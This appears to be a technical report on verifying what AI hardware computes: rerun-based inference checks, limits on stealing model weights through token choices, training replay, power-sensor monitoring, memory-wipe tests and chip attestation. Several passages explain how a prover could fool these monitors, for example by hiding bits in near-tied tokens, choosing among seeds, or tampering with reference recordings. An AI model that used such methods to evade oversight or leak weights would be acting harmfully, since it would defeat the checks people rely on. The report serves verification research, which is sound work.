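In the dishonest runs, the researchers changed one thing at a time. In one, they compressed the weights from 16 bits per number to 4, which makes a model cheaper to run but usually a little worse. In others, they compressed the cache, the model's working memory of the conversation, to 8 bits, or used the wrong seed. The smallest change was raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common, from 1.0 to 1.1.

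The following table shows how well the method separated honest from altered samples for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than guessing. The values cover only detector settings that flag fewer than 1% of honest samples.

| Tokens in the sample | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
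| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The abstract of *DiFR* claims a score above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but that figure includes detector settings with higher false alarm rates. With the 1% limit on false alarms, the verifier needs closer to 1,000 tokens. This is still only a couple of pages of text, so a verifier could check a great many samples.

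The method could not detect the temperature change in this test because the differences between the two types of GPU masked it. When the prover and verifier used the same GPUs and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. A different way of averaging that gives more weight to rare large gaps also helped detect some small changes.

Someone also has to decide which differences to accept as consistent with honest work. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, one widely used software package gave results that differed from the others by about as much as the 8-bit cache did. The researchers left that package out of their main comparison because including it would have meant tolerating differences as large as one of the changes they wanted to catch. States making an agreement would have to negotiate a list of acceptable software, and a prover might argue for including the noisiest package.

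A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares numbers from inside the model instead of the words it produces. The prover stores a compressed record of these numbers as it works, and the verifier compares it with one from a rerun. This method needs far less text. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, four tokens were enough to separate 4-bit weights perfectly from honest ones at the 1% limit. But a prover could write any text, run the correct model over it afterwards and submit the record. Activation-DiFR would confirm that the record matched the text, but not that the model had generated the text. Karvonen and colleagues therefore suggest using both methods when the verifier needs high confidence.

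### Limiting the theft of model weights

Any tolerance for mismatches lets a cheater hide information in the model's output. When two tokens nearly tie, the verifier has to accept either, so a hacked server could pick one to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. An accomplice posing as an ordinary user could then slowly collect the model's weights from its answers.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much could leak in this way. If the verifier would accept A different tokens at a given position, the choice between them can carry at most log₂(A) bits, which is zero bits for one acceptable token and one bit for two. In the paper's experiments, about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token. If each of these offered two choices, a 500-token answer could hide about 10 bits.

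They tested four models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters on 500 real user prompts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they estimate that checking would limit an attacker to sending less than 0.5% of the information they could send without it. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take over 200 days instead of about one. By then, the model might be out of date, or the company might have found the intruder.

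The method's false alarm rate is less clear. The paper's abstract gives a rate below 0.01, or 1%, while its list of contributions gives 0.01%. The difference matters because the method classifies single tokens. If errors are independent, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one false flag at a rate of 0.01% per token, compared with about 99% at a rate of 1%. The paper leaves the operator's security team to decide how to combine flags from many tokens.

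To address this gap, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, first measured how often tokens fail to match on a rerun when no one has cheated. Across four models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens failed to match. But 41% to 87% of complete answers contained at least one mismatch, so an alarm triggered by any mismatch would be useless.

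Their detector keeps a running total of evidence that starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the total by a number above 1 if the answer contained a suspicious mismatch and by a number below 1 if it didn't. For example, if 10% of honest answers contain such a mismatch, the detector could multiply by 2.8 after each of those answers and by 0.8 after every other one. For an honest server, the average multiplier is exactly 1 (0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8), so the total doesn't tend to grow. If an attack raised the share of suspicious answers to half, the total would typically pass 200 after about 13 answers.

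The alarm threshold in the experiments was 200. A standard theorem guarantees that an honest server has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever reaching it, however long the monitoring continues. The researchers allow another 0.5% for possible error in their measurement of the honest noise, so the total false alarm probability is at most 1%. With a fixed false alarm rate per token or per hour, by contrast, false alarms would accumulate as monitoring continued.

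The detector caught every simulated attack in which the attacker did not know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried the 2025 method, set to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It missed all of these attacks and flagged nearly every honest server. Rinberg and colleagues did not propose that alarm rule, so the comparison mainly shows that results depend heavily on how a verifier combines the evidence. The simulations also drew repeatedly on a small set of recorded answers, so they provide little evidence about rare events.

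Attackers who knew the seed did much better, because they could see which tokens nearly tied and cheat only there. On Qwen3-32B, the detector needed a median of 85 answers to catch such an attack when it leaked about 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest runs are noisier, it never caught one within 250 answers, even at 0.03 bits per token. The method can protect very large secrets much better than small ones, because at 0.03 bits per token an attacker would need more than 260 trillion tokens to steal a terabyte of weights, but only about 8,400 to send a 256-bit encryption key.

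### Making reruns match exactly

If honest reruns always matched to the last bit, the verifier would not need a tolerance. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* offers evidence that this is often possible with ordinary software. When he fixed the type of GPU, the software, the number format, the way the model was split between chips and the batch size, repeated runs gave identical results, as did separate A100s at two cloud companies. Differences that seemed random came mostly from unrecorded conditions.

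He found one source of true randomness. Some software for compressed models lets parallel circuits add their results in whatever order they finish, which can change from run to run. Switching to a different version of that software removed the randomness. Of the other conditions, only the batch size changes often during operation, and the prover could record it as one extra number each time the model runs. An earlier approach, which forces the software to give the same result for every batch size, made inference about 20% slower, although the Chinese company DeepSeek reports a much smaller slowdown for its V4 models.

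Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. It matched a complete pass through Qwen3 4B, a small model, bit for bit. This could help a verifier who does not trust or cannot buy the prover's type of chip. The program has to reproduce every rounding step, so it would probably be much slower than a GPU and better suited to settling disputes than to routine checks.

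Exact matching might also expose extra work on the same chips. If a prover secretly added a fifth request to a declared batch of four, the rounding of the other four answers would often change. But Cankaya found that some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and that batch size made no difference when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. A prover could look for such cases in advance and hide extra work there.

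Checking work by rerunning it is harder if the two sides use different chips. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes software that fixes the order of additions in a model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. The results were identical on three generations of Nvidia GPU in every case tested, but a full model also contains other operations. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) uses whole numbers, which avoid rounding differences because their sum is the same in any order. A model with half a billion parameters gave identical results on an Apple and an AMD processor, and a larger one gave the same result on six machines as on one. The prover would have to convert its models to this format and accept any loss of speed or quality.

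### Replaying part of a training run

To check training, the verifier loads a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights and the other numbers the training software needs), replays the steps that followed and checks whether it arrives at the next checkpoint. Jia and colleagues proposed this method in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning, partly to help developers prove that they had trained a model and not stolen it. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues showed that someone who had only the finished model could invent a series of checkpoints leading up to it, and then make tiny changes to the training data so that each step appeared to produce the next. This took much less computation than real training. Fang and colleagues found more general attacks that needed even less computation in 2023, and concluded that nobody could design a provably secure version without a better understanding of how training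 works. The attacks depend on the verifier tolerating rounding differences, which means that a false step only has to land close to the next checkpoint.

Proof-of-training-data, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023, adds further checks. The prover has to commit in advance to the random seed that determines the order of the data, which leaves less freedom to invent a training history afterwards. The verifier also tests whether each checkpoint does slightly better on the examples it supposedly saw most recently, since models tend to memorise these temporarily. In experiments, the checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time, but they might not catch new ones. Scher includes this approach in a broader proposal in which a data centre that both sides trust would rerun segments of training and test for this memorisation.

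Several designs from 2026 try to make replay practical. In *SciCheck* (2026), the prover publishes a single hash covering all the checkpoints from each pass through the data. A random number generated after the hash is published, such as the next entry in a public blockchain, then determines which segments are checked. The prover keeps those segments and deletes the rest, which saves a great deal of storage. *Training Witnesses* (2026) combines sampled replay with attestations from the computers that did the training.

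*OVIG* (2026) explains that the distance between checkpoints affects both how much data the prover stores and how much computation each check takes. In a run of 100,000 steps, a checkpoint every 1,000 steps means storing 100 checkpoints and replaying 1,000 steps for each check. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, each check replays only 100 steps, but the prover has to store 1,000 checkpoints. Rounding differences also build up less over shorter segments. *OVIG* accepts that an honest replay may not match exactly, because the checkers may have different chips or software. Cankaya's bit-exact results cover only inference, and training involves additional calculations and constant communication between chips.

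Random sampling is also less effective if the prover needs to cheat only once. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier replays 30. If 100 segments are false, the verifier has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 3%, but that one might be enough to insert weights from a secret training run. The verifier could first check segments where the weights changed unusually fast, since a sudden switch to different weights would stand out. The prover could make the switch less obvious by spreading it over many segments, but random checks would then be more likely to find a false one.

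Some newer training methods might reduce the number of computers needed for replay. They divide the chips into groups that train separately for many steps and only occasionally combine their results. Until the results are combined, each group's work depends only on its starting weights, its settings and its share of the data. A verifier could perhaps replay one group without the others, and check separately that the prover had combined the groups' results correctly. With 50 equal groups, replaying one would take about a fiftieth of the computers needed to replay them all, although each group would still need to be large enough to train a full copy of the model.

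This conjecture assumes that training within a group can be made exactly repeatable, and that the groups combine their results on a fixed schedule or record when they do. The same methods also make it easier to spread a secret training run across several smaller sites, so they could hurt verification overall.

### Proving which model a customer is using

Companies have reasons to want these checks even without an international agreement. Many firms sell access to the same open models, and customers can't easily tell whether a cheaper service has compressed the weights. When the developer of Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, compared the firms offering it, some scored only 61–72% for similarity to the original in how they used software tools. Developers can also miss faults in their own services. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a bug had gone unnoticed for weeks, sometimes causing Thai or Chinese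 characters to appear in answers to English questions.

Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR to check five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to those of the uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. At least two of the three used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference and isn't necessarily a fault. The method can show that a service differs from the reference version, but not why.

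The researchers ran this test with random word choice switched off, so they did not need the companies' seeds. However, a dishonest company could handle such requests differently from ordinary ones. Checking ordinary traffic requires the seeds and the exact procedure for choosing words. The checker also needs the model's weights. Customers of closed models such as Claude or ChatGPT don't have these, so the developer or an auditor with access to the weights would have to do the checking.

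A similar problem arises when a customer pays a developer to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the customer's data. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the customer reruns selected blocks of the work inside a protected part of a computer that keeps the developer's weights secret. The results must match the developer's record within a small tolerance.

Participants at a May 2026 workshop that the research organisation FAR.AI held with the Center for AI Safety showed considerable interest in proving which version of a model is running. The organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), describes such proof as commercially useful and apparently achievable with current methods. It would also help a developer detect tampering by its own staff.

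According to the same summary, Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs to tie them to a specific set of weights. The summary does not mention a finished prototype, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has delivered one. Keri Warr, an Anthropic employee, co-authored *DiFR* and both papers on weight theft, but none of them presents its method as the promised prototype. By itself, a signature would show only that someone with the company's key signed the output, so a rival would want a rerun or other evidence that the stated weights had produced it.

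### Larger models, mixed hardware and hostile provers

The detection experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, while the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes. Such models run on many chips and use shortcuts that the experiments left out. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a verifier could check this if the prover recorded which tokens the large model had accepted, but they did not test the method. Amodo's pilot system, which combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s, should provide some evidence from more realistic equipment.

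Rival states may also have different chips. Small changes were hard to detect even with just two types of Nvidia GPU, which suggests that reruns on another manufacturer's chips could be much less sensitive. Exact methods might solve this, but so far researchers have shown them to work across different hardware only for parts of models, for small models or in emulation.

A hostile prover could also try to make its honest work look noisier. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set their alarm by measuring honest traffic, so a prover who could choose a noisy model or software package before this measurement could cheat more afterwards without setting off the alarm. Their guarantee also assumes that users keep asking similar kinds of questions. A prover with outside accomplices could change the questions, and might find some that produce unusually many near-ties.

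Researchers have tested only a few ways of cheating, but a state with skilled engineers and its own copy of the verification software could try thousands. Karvonen and colleagues showed that a simpler check, which measures how improbable the text is, on average, under the model, fails if the cheater adjusts the temperature to compensate. Token-DiFR withstood this attack. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested two strategies for forging a record of the model's internal calculations, and both failed against a verifier that checks random paths through the record.

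Even an exact rerun can miss a hidden message if the prover controls the seeds. The prover could answer the same question with about 1,000 different seeds and send whichever answer encoded the 10 bits it wanted to leak. That answer would pass the check, because the approved model produces it from that seed. The verifier could prevent this by having the seeds fixed in advance. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest requiring the server to produce tokens at a minimum speed, which would leave an attacker less time to search for a suitable answer.

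## Experiments with power readings and memory tests

Recomputation can confirm that declared work took place, but the verifier also needs evidence that the chips did nothing else. Researchers have looked for this evidence in two physical measurements that don't rely on the chip's own activity reports. Sensors on the power supply show roughly what kind of work a chip is doing, and memory tests limit how much hidden data it can hold.

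### Why training and inference draw power differently

Training repeats a cycle in which the chips run the model on some examples, work backwards through it to find how each weight should change, and then update the weights. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, with little arithmetic, so a chip's power draw dips briefly. When many chips train a model together, they also stop calculating at the same moment to exchange results. The whole site's power draw therefore rises and falls about once a second.

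Inference has no backward pass or weight update. A chip processes the user's prompt in a short burst of intense arithmetic, then generates the answer one token at a time. Generation depends more on memory speed. Servers continually add new requests and drop finished ones, so the power draw varies without a steady rhythm.

A verifier can pick up these patterns with a Rogowski coil, a loop that clips around a power cable and senses the changing magnetic field of the current inside. The coil's main advantage over the chip's built-in counters is that the prover's software cannot simply report a false number, though the prover can still alter the reading by changing what the chip does. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that the built-in counters identified training with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of GPU, falling to 43–87% for the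 most difficult disguised work. But *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that an operator who controls the software could forge the counters or replay old readings. Because of this weakness, a Manifund funding request, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, proposes building outside sensors.

An outside sensor still needs protection. The verifier has to guard the probe and the cables, which probably means keeping inspectors on site.

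### How much a power reading gives away

A power reading reveals much less about the prover's business than logs or network traffic would. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this coarseness as an advantage for international agreements, where the parties worry most about leaking valuable information.

A sensor's sampling rate limits how much information it can leak. A meter that takes two 16-bit readings a second produces about 346 kilobytes a day. Even if every bit carried secret information, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 8,000 years. A probe that takes 10 million such readings a second produces about 1.7 terabytes a day. Most of that would be noise, but fast signals can be revealing. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from physical signals. Kulp's group at MATS, a research training programme, has also studied how a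 mixture-of-experts model's choice of experts can leak enough information to reconstruct a user's text.

The parties would therefore want the slowest sensor that is still accurate enough. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their detector lost little accuracy when they kept one in 256 readings. The prover would still reveal some things, such as how busy its data centre is.

### Recognising training on a single chip

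At the AViD workshop in May 2026, Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp discussed their initial work on classifying a chip's activity from its power draw without exposing secrets. The organisers' summary contains no results, but Kulp and Simone Gargiulo published measurements a few months later. They clipped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples. The samples covered 17 openly available models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. They trained a detector on some of the models and tested it on others. The detector sorted the samples into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

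They then recorded 680 samples of training that they had disguised in four ways. They let the detector learn from three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. For three of the four disguises, it recognised training at least 99% of the time. For the hardest one, the rate was between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, but adding a rule that checks for the dip during the weight update raised it to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so a prover who escaped detection would still need more time or more chips.

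This type of detector has to learn from examples of forbidden work, and a prover may invent a disguise that is not among them. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a preprint from November 2026, Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne instead tried a detector that learns only what permitted work looks like and flags anything else.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one H200 GPU as it did permitted and forbidden work. The permitted work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The model was tiny, with 168 million parameters. He cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 numbers that capture the pattern of the current but not its overall size. The detector, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the windows into groups at random. An unusual window tends to end up alone after only a few splits, which gives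 it a high score. Kimpson set the threshold for a suspicious score so that 5% of windows from separate recordings of permitted work were above it.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows with prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor on a separate day's recordings, in which 188 episodes of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, interrupted permitted inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. The detections include 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on, which Kimpson left out of the median.

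The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the GPU was idle for about 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm came. It generated answers for less than half an hour, so the true rate for a working chip could be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour (the 95% upper limit). The recordings from that day contained no permitted prompt reading.

An alarm also means only that the chip did something undeclared. When the GPU did work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, and its scores could not distinguish this work from training. Before running a new type of job, a data centre would have to declare it and let the verifier record it.

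Kimpson also rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's detectors and tested them on his own recordings. The version trained on examples of disguised training caught all three runs in which training shared the GPU with inference, but it also classified every window of permitted prompt reading as training. The version trained without those examples missed one of the three runs completely. The two studies processed their signals differently, which may explain part of these errors. The results still suggest that a verifier can't assume a detector will work outside the conditions in which it was developed.

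### When the reference recording is wrong

A monitor trained only on recordings of permitted work is only as good as those recordings. The prover's own chips have to produce the recordings, which gives the prover a chance to interfere with them.

When Kimpson used only recordings of answer writing, both to train the detector and to set the threshold, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU sat idle. That made it unusable, but a verifier would at least notice the problem. He then added idle recordings to the set that determined the threshold, without training the detector on them. The detector gave those recordings very high scores, which pushed the threshold above the scores for model training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

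A prover could cause the same failure on purpose by training while the verifier makes the reference recording. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one of the hidden training runs altogether. It still raised no alarms on permitted work. Adding training to the recordings the detector learns from can also stop it from detecting training, because it then classifies training as normal.

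The verifier can test the monitor by running some known training and checking whether the monitor flags it. This would have exposed the mistake with the idle recordings, since that monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. The test would not have exposed the 18 added windows, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training while missing the hidden run. A useful test would have to use training disguised much as the prover disguises it, so the verifier would still have to guess, in part, how a prover might cheat.

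Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the reference recording and repeat it over several days. In a rough test, comparison with a short reference from one session flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days. The verifier cannot see what a chip is computing, so it would also need other evidence that no training took place during the recording.

### False alarms across 100,000 chips

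If 100,000 chips each had an independent monitor like Kimpson's, they would produce 2.4 million hours of monitoring a day. At one alarm every 8.8 hours, that would be

2,400,000 / 8.8 ≈ 273,000 alarms a day

This is only an illustration, because it extrapolates from one alarm on a single, mostly idle GPU. If false alarms occur at random, one alarm in 8.8 hours is consistent with anything from about 7,000 to 1.5 million a day across the data centre. Even 7,000 a day would mean about five alarms a minute, far too many for people to investigate.

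The verifier might reduce the number of false alarms by pooling signals from many chips. A large training run uses thousands of chips at once, so it should set off many monitors. Suppose each chip's monitor gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time and these errors are unrelated. In a group of 1,000 chips, about one monitor would be giving a false alarm at any moment, and the chance of ten or more doing so at once would be about one in nine million. A training run across the whole group would easily set off more than ten. In practice the errors would often be related, since a software update or a change in cooling could affect every chip in the building. A run on fewer than ten chips could also go unnoticed.

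Another option is to measure many chips with one sensor, such as one for each rack of 72. If the alarm rate per sensor stayed the same, the total number of alarms would fall to about 3,800 a day. It is unknown whether the rate would stay the same, because Kimpson did not test one probe on several GPUs. The combined signal might hide a small training run among the other chips' work.

### One meter for a whole site

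*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham, extends pooling to a single meter for an entire facility. They had no recordings from a real data centre, so they simulated one in which a large job, either training or inference, ran alongside eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs.

Their detector looks for the once-a-second cycle of training, which is difficult to find because its speed varies. Every step has to wait for the slowest chip, so a hot chip or a busy network link can slow the whole run for minutes or hours. A test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs when the speed was steady, but only 23% when it varied moderately.

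The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. They divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measure how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. The detector then looks for the path from frame to frame with the highest score:

score = (total strength along the path − total size of its jumps in frequency) / number of frames

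A training run leaves a strong line that moves slowly, so a path can follow it without large jumps. During inference, the strongest frequency jumps at random, so any path that follows it loses points. When the simulated operator did not try to hide, the method detected at least 96% of training runs in five minutes, with a 1% false alarm rate. An ordinary meter could be enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

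One false alarm in every 100 five-minute windows would still mean about three a day at each site. The researchers tested eight ways of hiding training, and the most effective concealed it in up to 73% of five-minute windows. When the detector combined a whole day's windows, it still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. With one such decision a day, a site would have a false alarm about once every three years. In small training experiments, the most effective hiding method also needed 93–267% more computing to reach the same result.

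These results depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real data centre. Other equipment with a similar rhythm of power use could set off the detector, and the detector might miss training in which the chips do not work in step. Energy storage between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the signal, and many operators already want to smooth their power draw for ordinary engineering reasons.

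### How much hidden work a power reading can rule out

To check a rule that limits total computing, a verifier must measure how much computing took place as well as recognise training. Power readings don't reliably show this amount, because the energy per operation varies with the numbers being multiplied, the number format, the chip's voltage and where the data are stored, all of which the prover controls. A chip that does a little work inefficiently can draw as much power as one that does a lot of work efficiently.

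Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much work could hide in this uncertainty. Leaving aside the energy for idling and cooling, the limit as a share of the chips' capacity is

hidden share = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that one declared operation could plausibly take, and r_hidden is the least energy for a hidden operation. Suppose the declared work uses half of the capacity, each declared operation takes between 0.8 and 1 unit of energy, and a hidden one takes 0.5. The prover could use 0.8 units for each declared operation, claim to have used 1, and use the difference for hidden work equal to 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 20% of capacity. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

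Measurements on A100s gave a worst case in which hidden work could reach 116% of capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip runs some number formats faster than others, and the hidden work might use a faster format than the declared work. This upper limit may not be achievable in practice, but the researchers found a schedule of work that could hide at least 41%. If the verifier had much more information, including the ability to rerun the declared work under known conditions, the limit fell to 5.9%.

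In a data centre with 100,000 chips, even 5.9% would be equivalent to 5,900 chips working full time, compared with about 315 for the forbidden run in Shavit's example. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power readings alone only weakly constrain the amount of computing. A verifier could combine them with a test for the rhythm of training, which would make some of this hidden capacity harder to use for training.

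### Filling a chip's memory

A chip cannot run a model efficiently without holding its weights in memory, so a verifier could also check what the memory contains. Suppose a chip has 80 GB of memory and a forbidden model takes up 70 GB. The verifier gives the chip 80 GB of random data to store, which the prover cannot compress because it has no pattern. If the prover keeps the model, it has room for only 10 GB of the data. The verifier then asks for small pieces from random locations and allows very little time for each answer. Each request has an 87.5% chance of landing on a piece that the chip no longer has.

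As with sampled work, the chance that n requests all fail to catch the prover is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the share of memory that the hidden data takes up. For the 70 GB model, the verifier has a 98% chance of catching the prover with two requests. Smaller amounts of data take more requests to find, as the following table shows for the 80 GB chip.

| Hidden data | Share of memory | Requests for a 95% chance of catching it |
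|---|---|---|
| 70 GB | 87.5% | 2 |
| 10 GB | 12.5% | 23 |
| 1 GB | 1.25% | 239 |
| 100 MB | 0.125% | 2,396 |

The time limit stops the prover from fetching the missing pieces from elsewhere. The verifier also has to know how much memory the device has, since the test does not cover a memory chip that the prover has not mentioned.

A device that has filled its memory with new data must have erased the old, so computer scientists call this test a proof of secure erasure. According to *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019), Perito and Tsudik argued that such a proof can also show that a device contains no malicious software. Most early versions assumed that nobody could help the device during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) instead makes the more realistic assumption that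 any outside help is relatively slow.

Sending enough random data to fill an AI data centre's memory would take a long time. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey on Amodo's blog, estimates two to three hours for a rack with 500 terabytes of memory and disks. Amodo instead used the method of Bursuc and colleagues, in which the verifier sends a short seed and the device generates the data itself. Each piece is a hash of several earlier pieces. If the device deletes a piece, it has to repeat a long series of calculations to get it back. The verifier can compute in advance the pieces it plans to request and does not have to store the rest.

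The time limit has to be shorter than this recalculation takes. Amodo assumed a limit of one millisecond, in which its test processor could compute about 40,900 hashes, and designed the data so that recovering a missing piece would take at least 65,536. That margin is only about 1.6 times, so the verifier needs a reliable estimate of the prover's hardware speed. A millisecond is also long enough to fetch data from a nearby machine over a fast network. The prover could therefore move a hidden model from one machine to the next unless the verifier fills the memory of all connected machines at once or cuts them off from each other.

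Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, overwriting more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory, as well as an attached disk. It then measured how fast an H200 system could generate the data. Amodo had not yet wiped Nvidia's newer GB200 system, but samdorey estimates from these measurements that wiping one tray of it would take about 43 minutes. Wiping the tray's disks as well could take more than 24 hours, because the disk in the test slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed after about the first 12 GB.

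### What happens between challenges

At the AViD workshop, Mauricio Baker proposed basing proofs of what a data centre is doing on memory challenges or proofs of erasure. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the aim is to avoid adding or replacing hardware in data centres, which would be expensive and slow and could create security problems. Amodo's experiments tested the erasure step that such a system might rely on, but not whether a verifier could use it to establish what work the chips had done.

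The main weakness of a memory test is that it covers only the moment when it runs. Once it ends, the prover can delete the random data and load the 70 GB model in less than two seconds over a 400-gigabit link. The verifier can't leave the random data in place, because a chip whose memory is full of it can't do useful work.

A memory test could leave an approved model on the chip. If a 70 GB model is running on an 80 GB chip, the verifier might fill 5 GB of the remaining space with random data and leave 5 GB for working memory. A second 70 GB model would not fit unless the prover removed the approved one. The verifier would therefore also have to challenge the chip to show that the approved weights were still in memory, perhaps checking the answers against a copy in a sealed verification cluster.

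Sending challenges at unpredictable times makes it riskier for a prover to swap models between them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a scheme in which the verifier places data in a GPU's fast memory, sends challenges at random intervals, and checks both the answer and how long it takes. If the prover removed the data for one hour a day, each challenge would have about a 4% chance of detecting the removal, and the verifier would need 71 challenges for a 95% chance. The check would fail if the prover had enough warning to put the data back.

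The purpose of regular full wipes, as in Plan A and Cankaya's design, is instead to destroy any hidden results that the prover has not yet sent out past the network taps. How often a verifier can practically wipe a machine depends on how long each wipe takes. One 43-minute wipe a day would take up about 3% of a chip's time. If the disks made each wipe take 24 hours, even one wipe a week would take up a seventh of the chip's time, so a practical system may have to keep its disks outside the racks it wipes.

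Each wipe would also leave some memory untouched, because the machine needs a minimal operating system and drivers to run the test. samdorey expects this memory to total less than 1 GiB per system. That is too small for the weights of a large model, but it could hold more than 100 million words of plain text. Network switches also have memory, which Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe.

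## Chips that report on themselves, and cryptographic proofs

Outside measurements give the verifier only a rough picture of what a chip is doing. The chip has exact information, such as which software it has loaded, and many recent chips can sign a statement about it, called an attestation. An attestation takes little computing to make or check, but the verifier can rely on it only if the chip is secure. Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on the chip's security, but they take much more computing.

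### How a chip attests to its software

Attestation begins at the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key, a long number that should never leave the chip. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the chip's signatures, but not to forge them. The manufacturer signs a certificate to confirm that this public key belongs to a genuine chip.

When the chip starts up, it computes a hash of each piece of software before running it and stores these hashes, called measurements, where later software can't change them. To check the chip, the verifier sends it a new random number, which the chip signs together with the measurements. The verifier confirms that the certificate came from the manufacturer, that the signature matches the public key, and that the measurements match the approved software. Because the random number is new each time, the prover can't reuse an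 old attestation.

The measurements can include a hash of a model's weights. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, some AI chips can already show that they have loaded the expected model, that nobody has tampered with the code, and that the work is running in an encrypted environment. Encryption hides the work even from the computer's owner, so two parties can combine their secrets without seeing each other's. At the workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined described audits that use similar technical protections, so that the developer and the auditor don't have to share the model or the test questions with each other.

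An attestation identifies the software, but the verifier still has to work out what that software can do. If the approved program lets its operator train a model, a valid attestation does not rule out training. A flaw in the program could also let the prover take control of it after the measurement, without changing the hashes. Each attestation covers only one chip, so if a prover with 1,000 chips supplies 900 valid attestations, the verifier learns nothing about the other 100.

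### Whom the verifier has to trust

Anyone who copies the secret key out of a chip can sign false measurements on an ordinary computer. The manufacturer's signing key is even more valuable, because a thief could use it to certify chips that do not exist. The verifier therefore has to trust that the designer left no security holes, that the manufacturer built the chip as designed, and that whoever holds the keys keeps them safe.

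Two companies that buy from the same chipmaker may be comfortable with this, but rival states probably would not be. If China used American chips, it would have to believe that the US government had not obtained the keys or ordered a hidden feature. If China used its own chips, the US would have to believe that the Chinese government had not told the manufacturer to certify false attestations. The organisers of the AViD workshop think that attestations from inside a hostile state's data centre are probably not enough on their own. Cankaya's design avoids the problem by having each side trust only its own computers.

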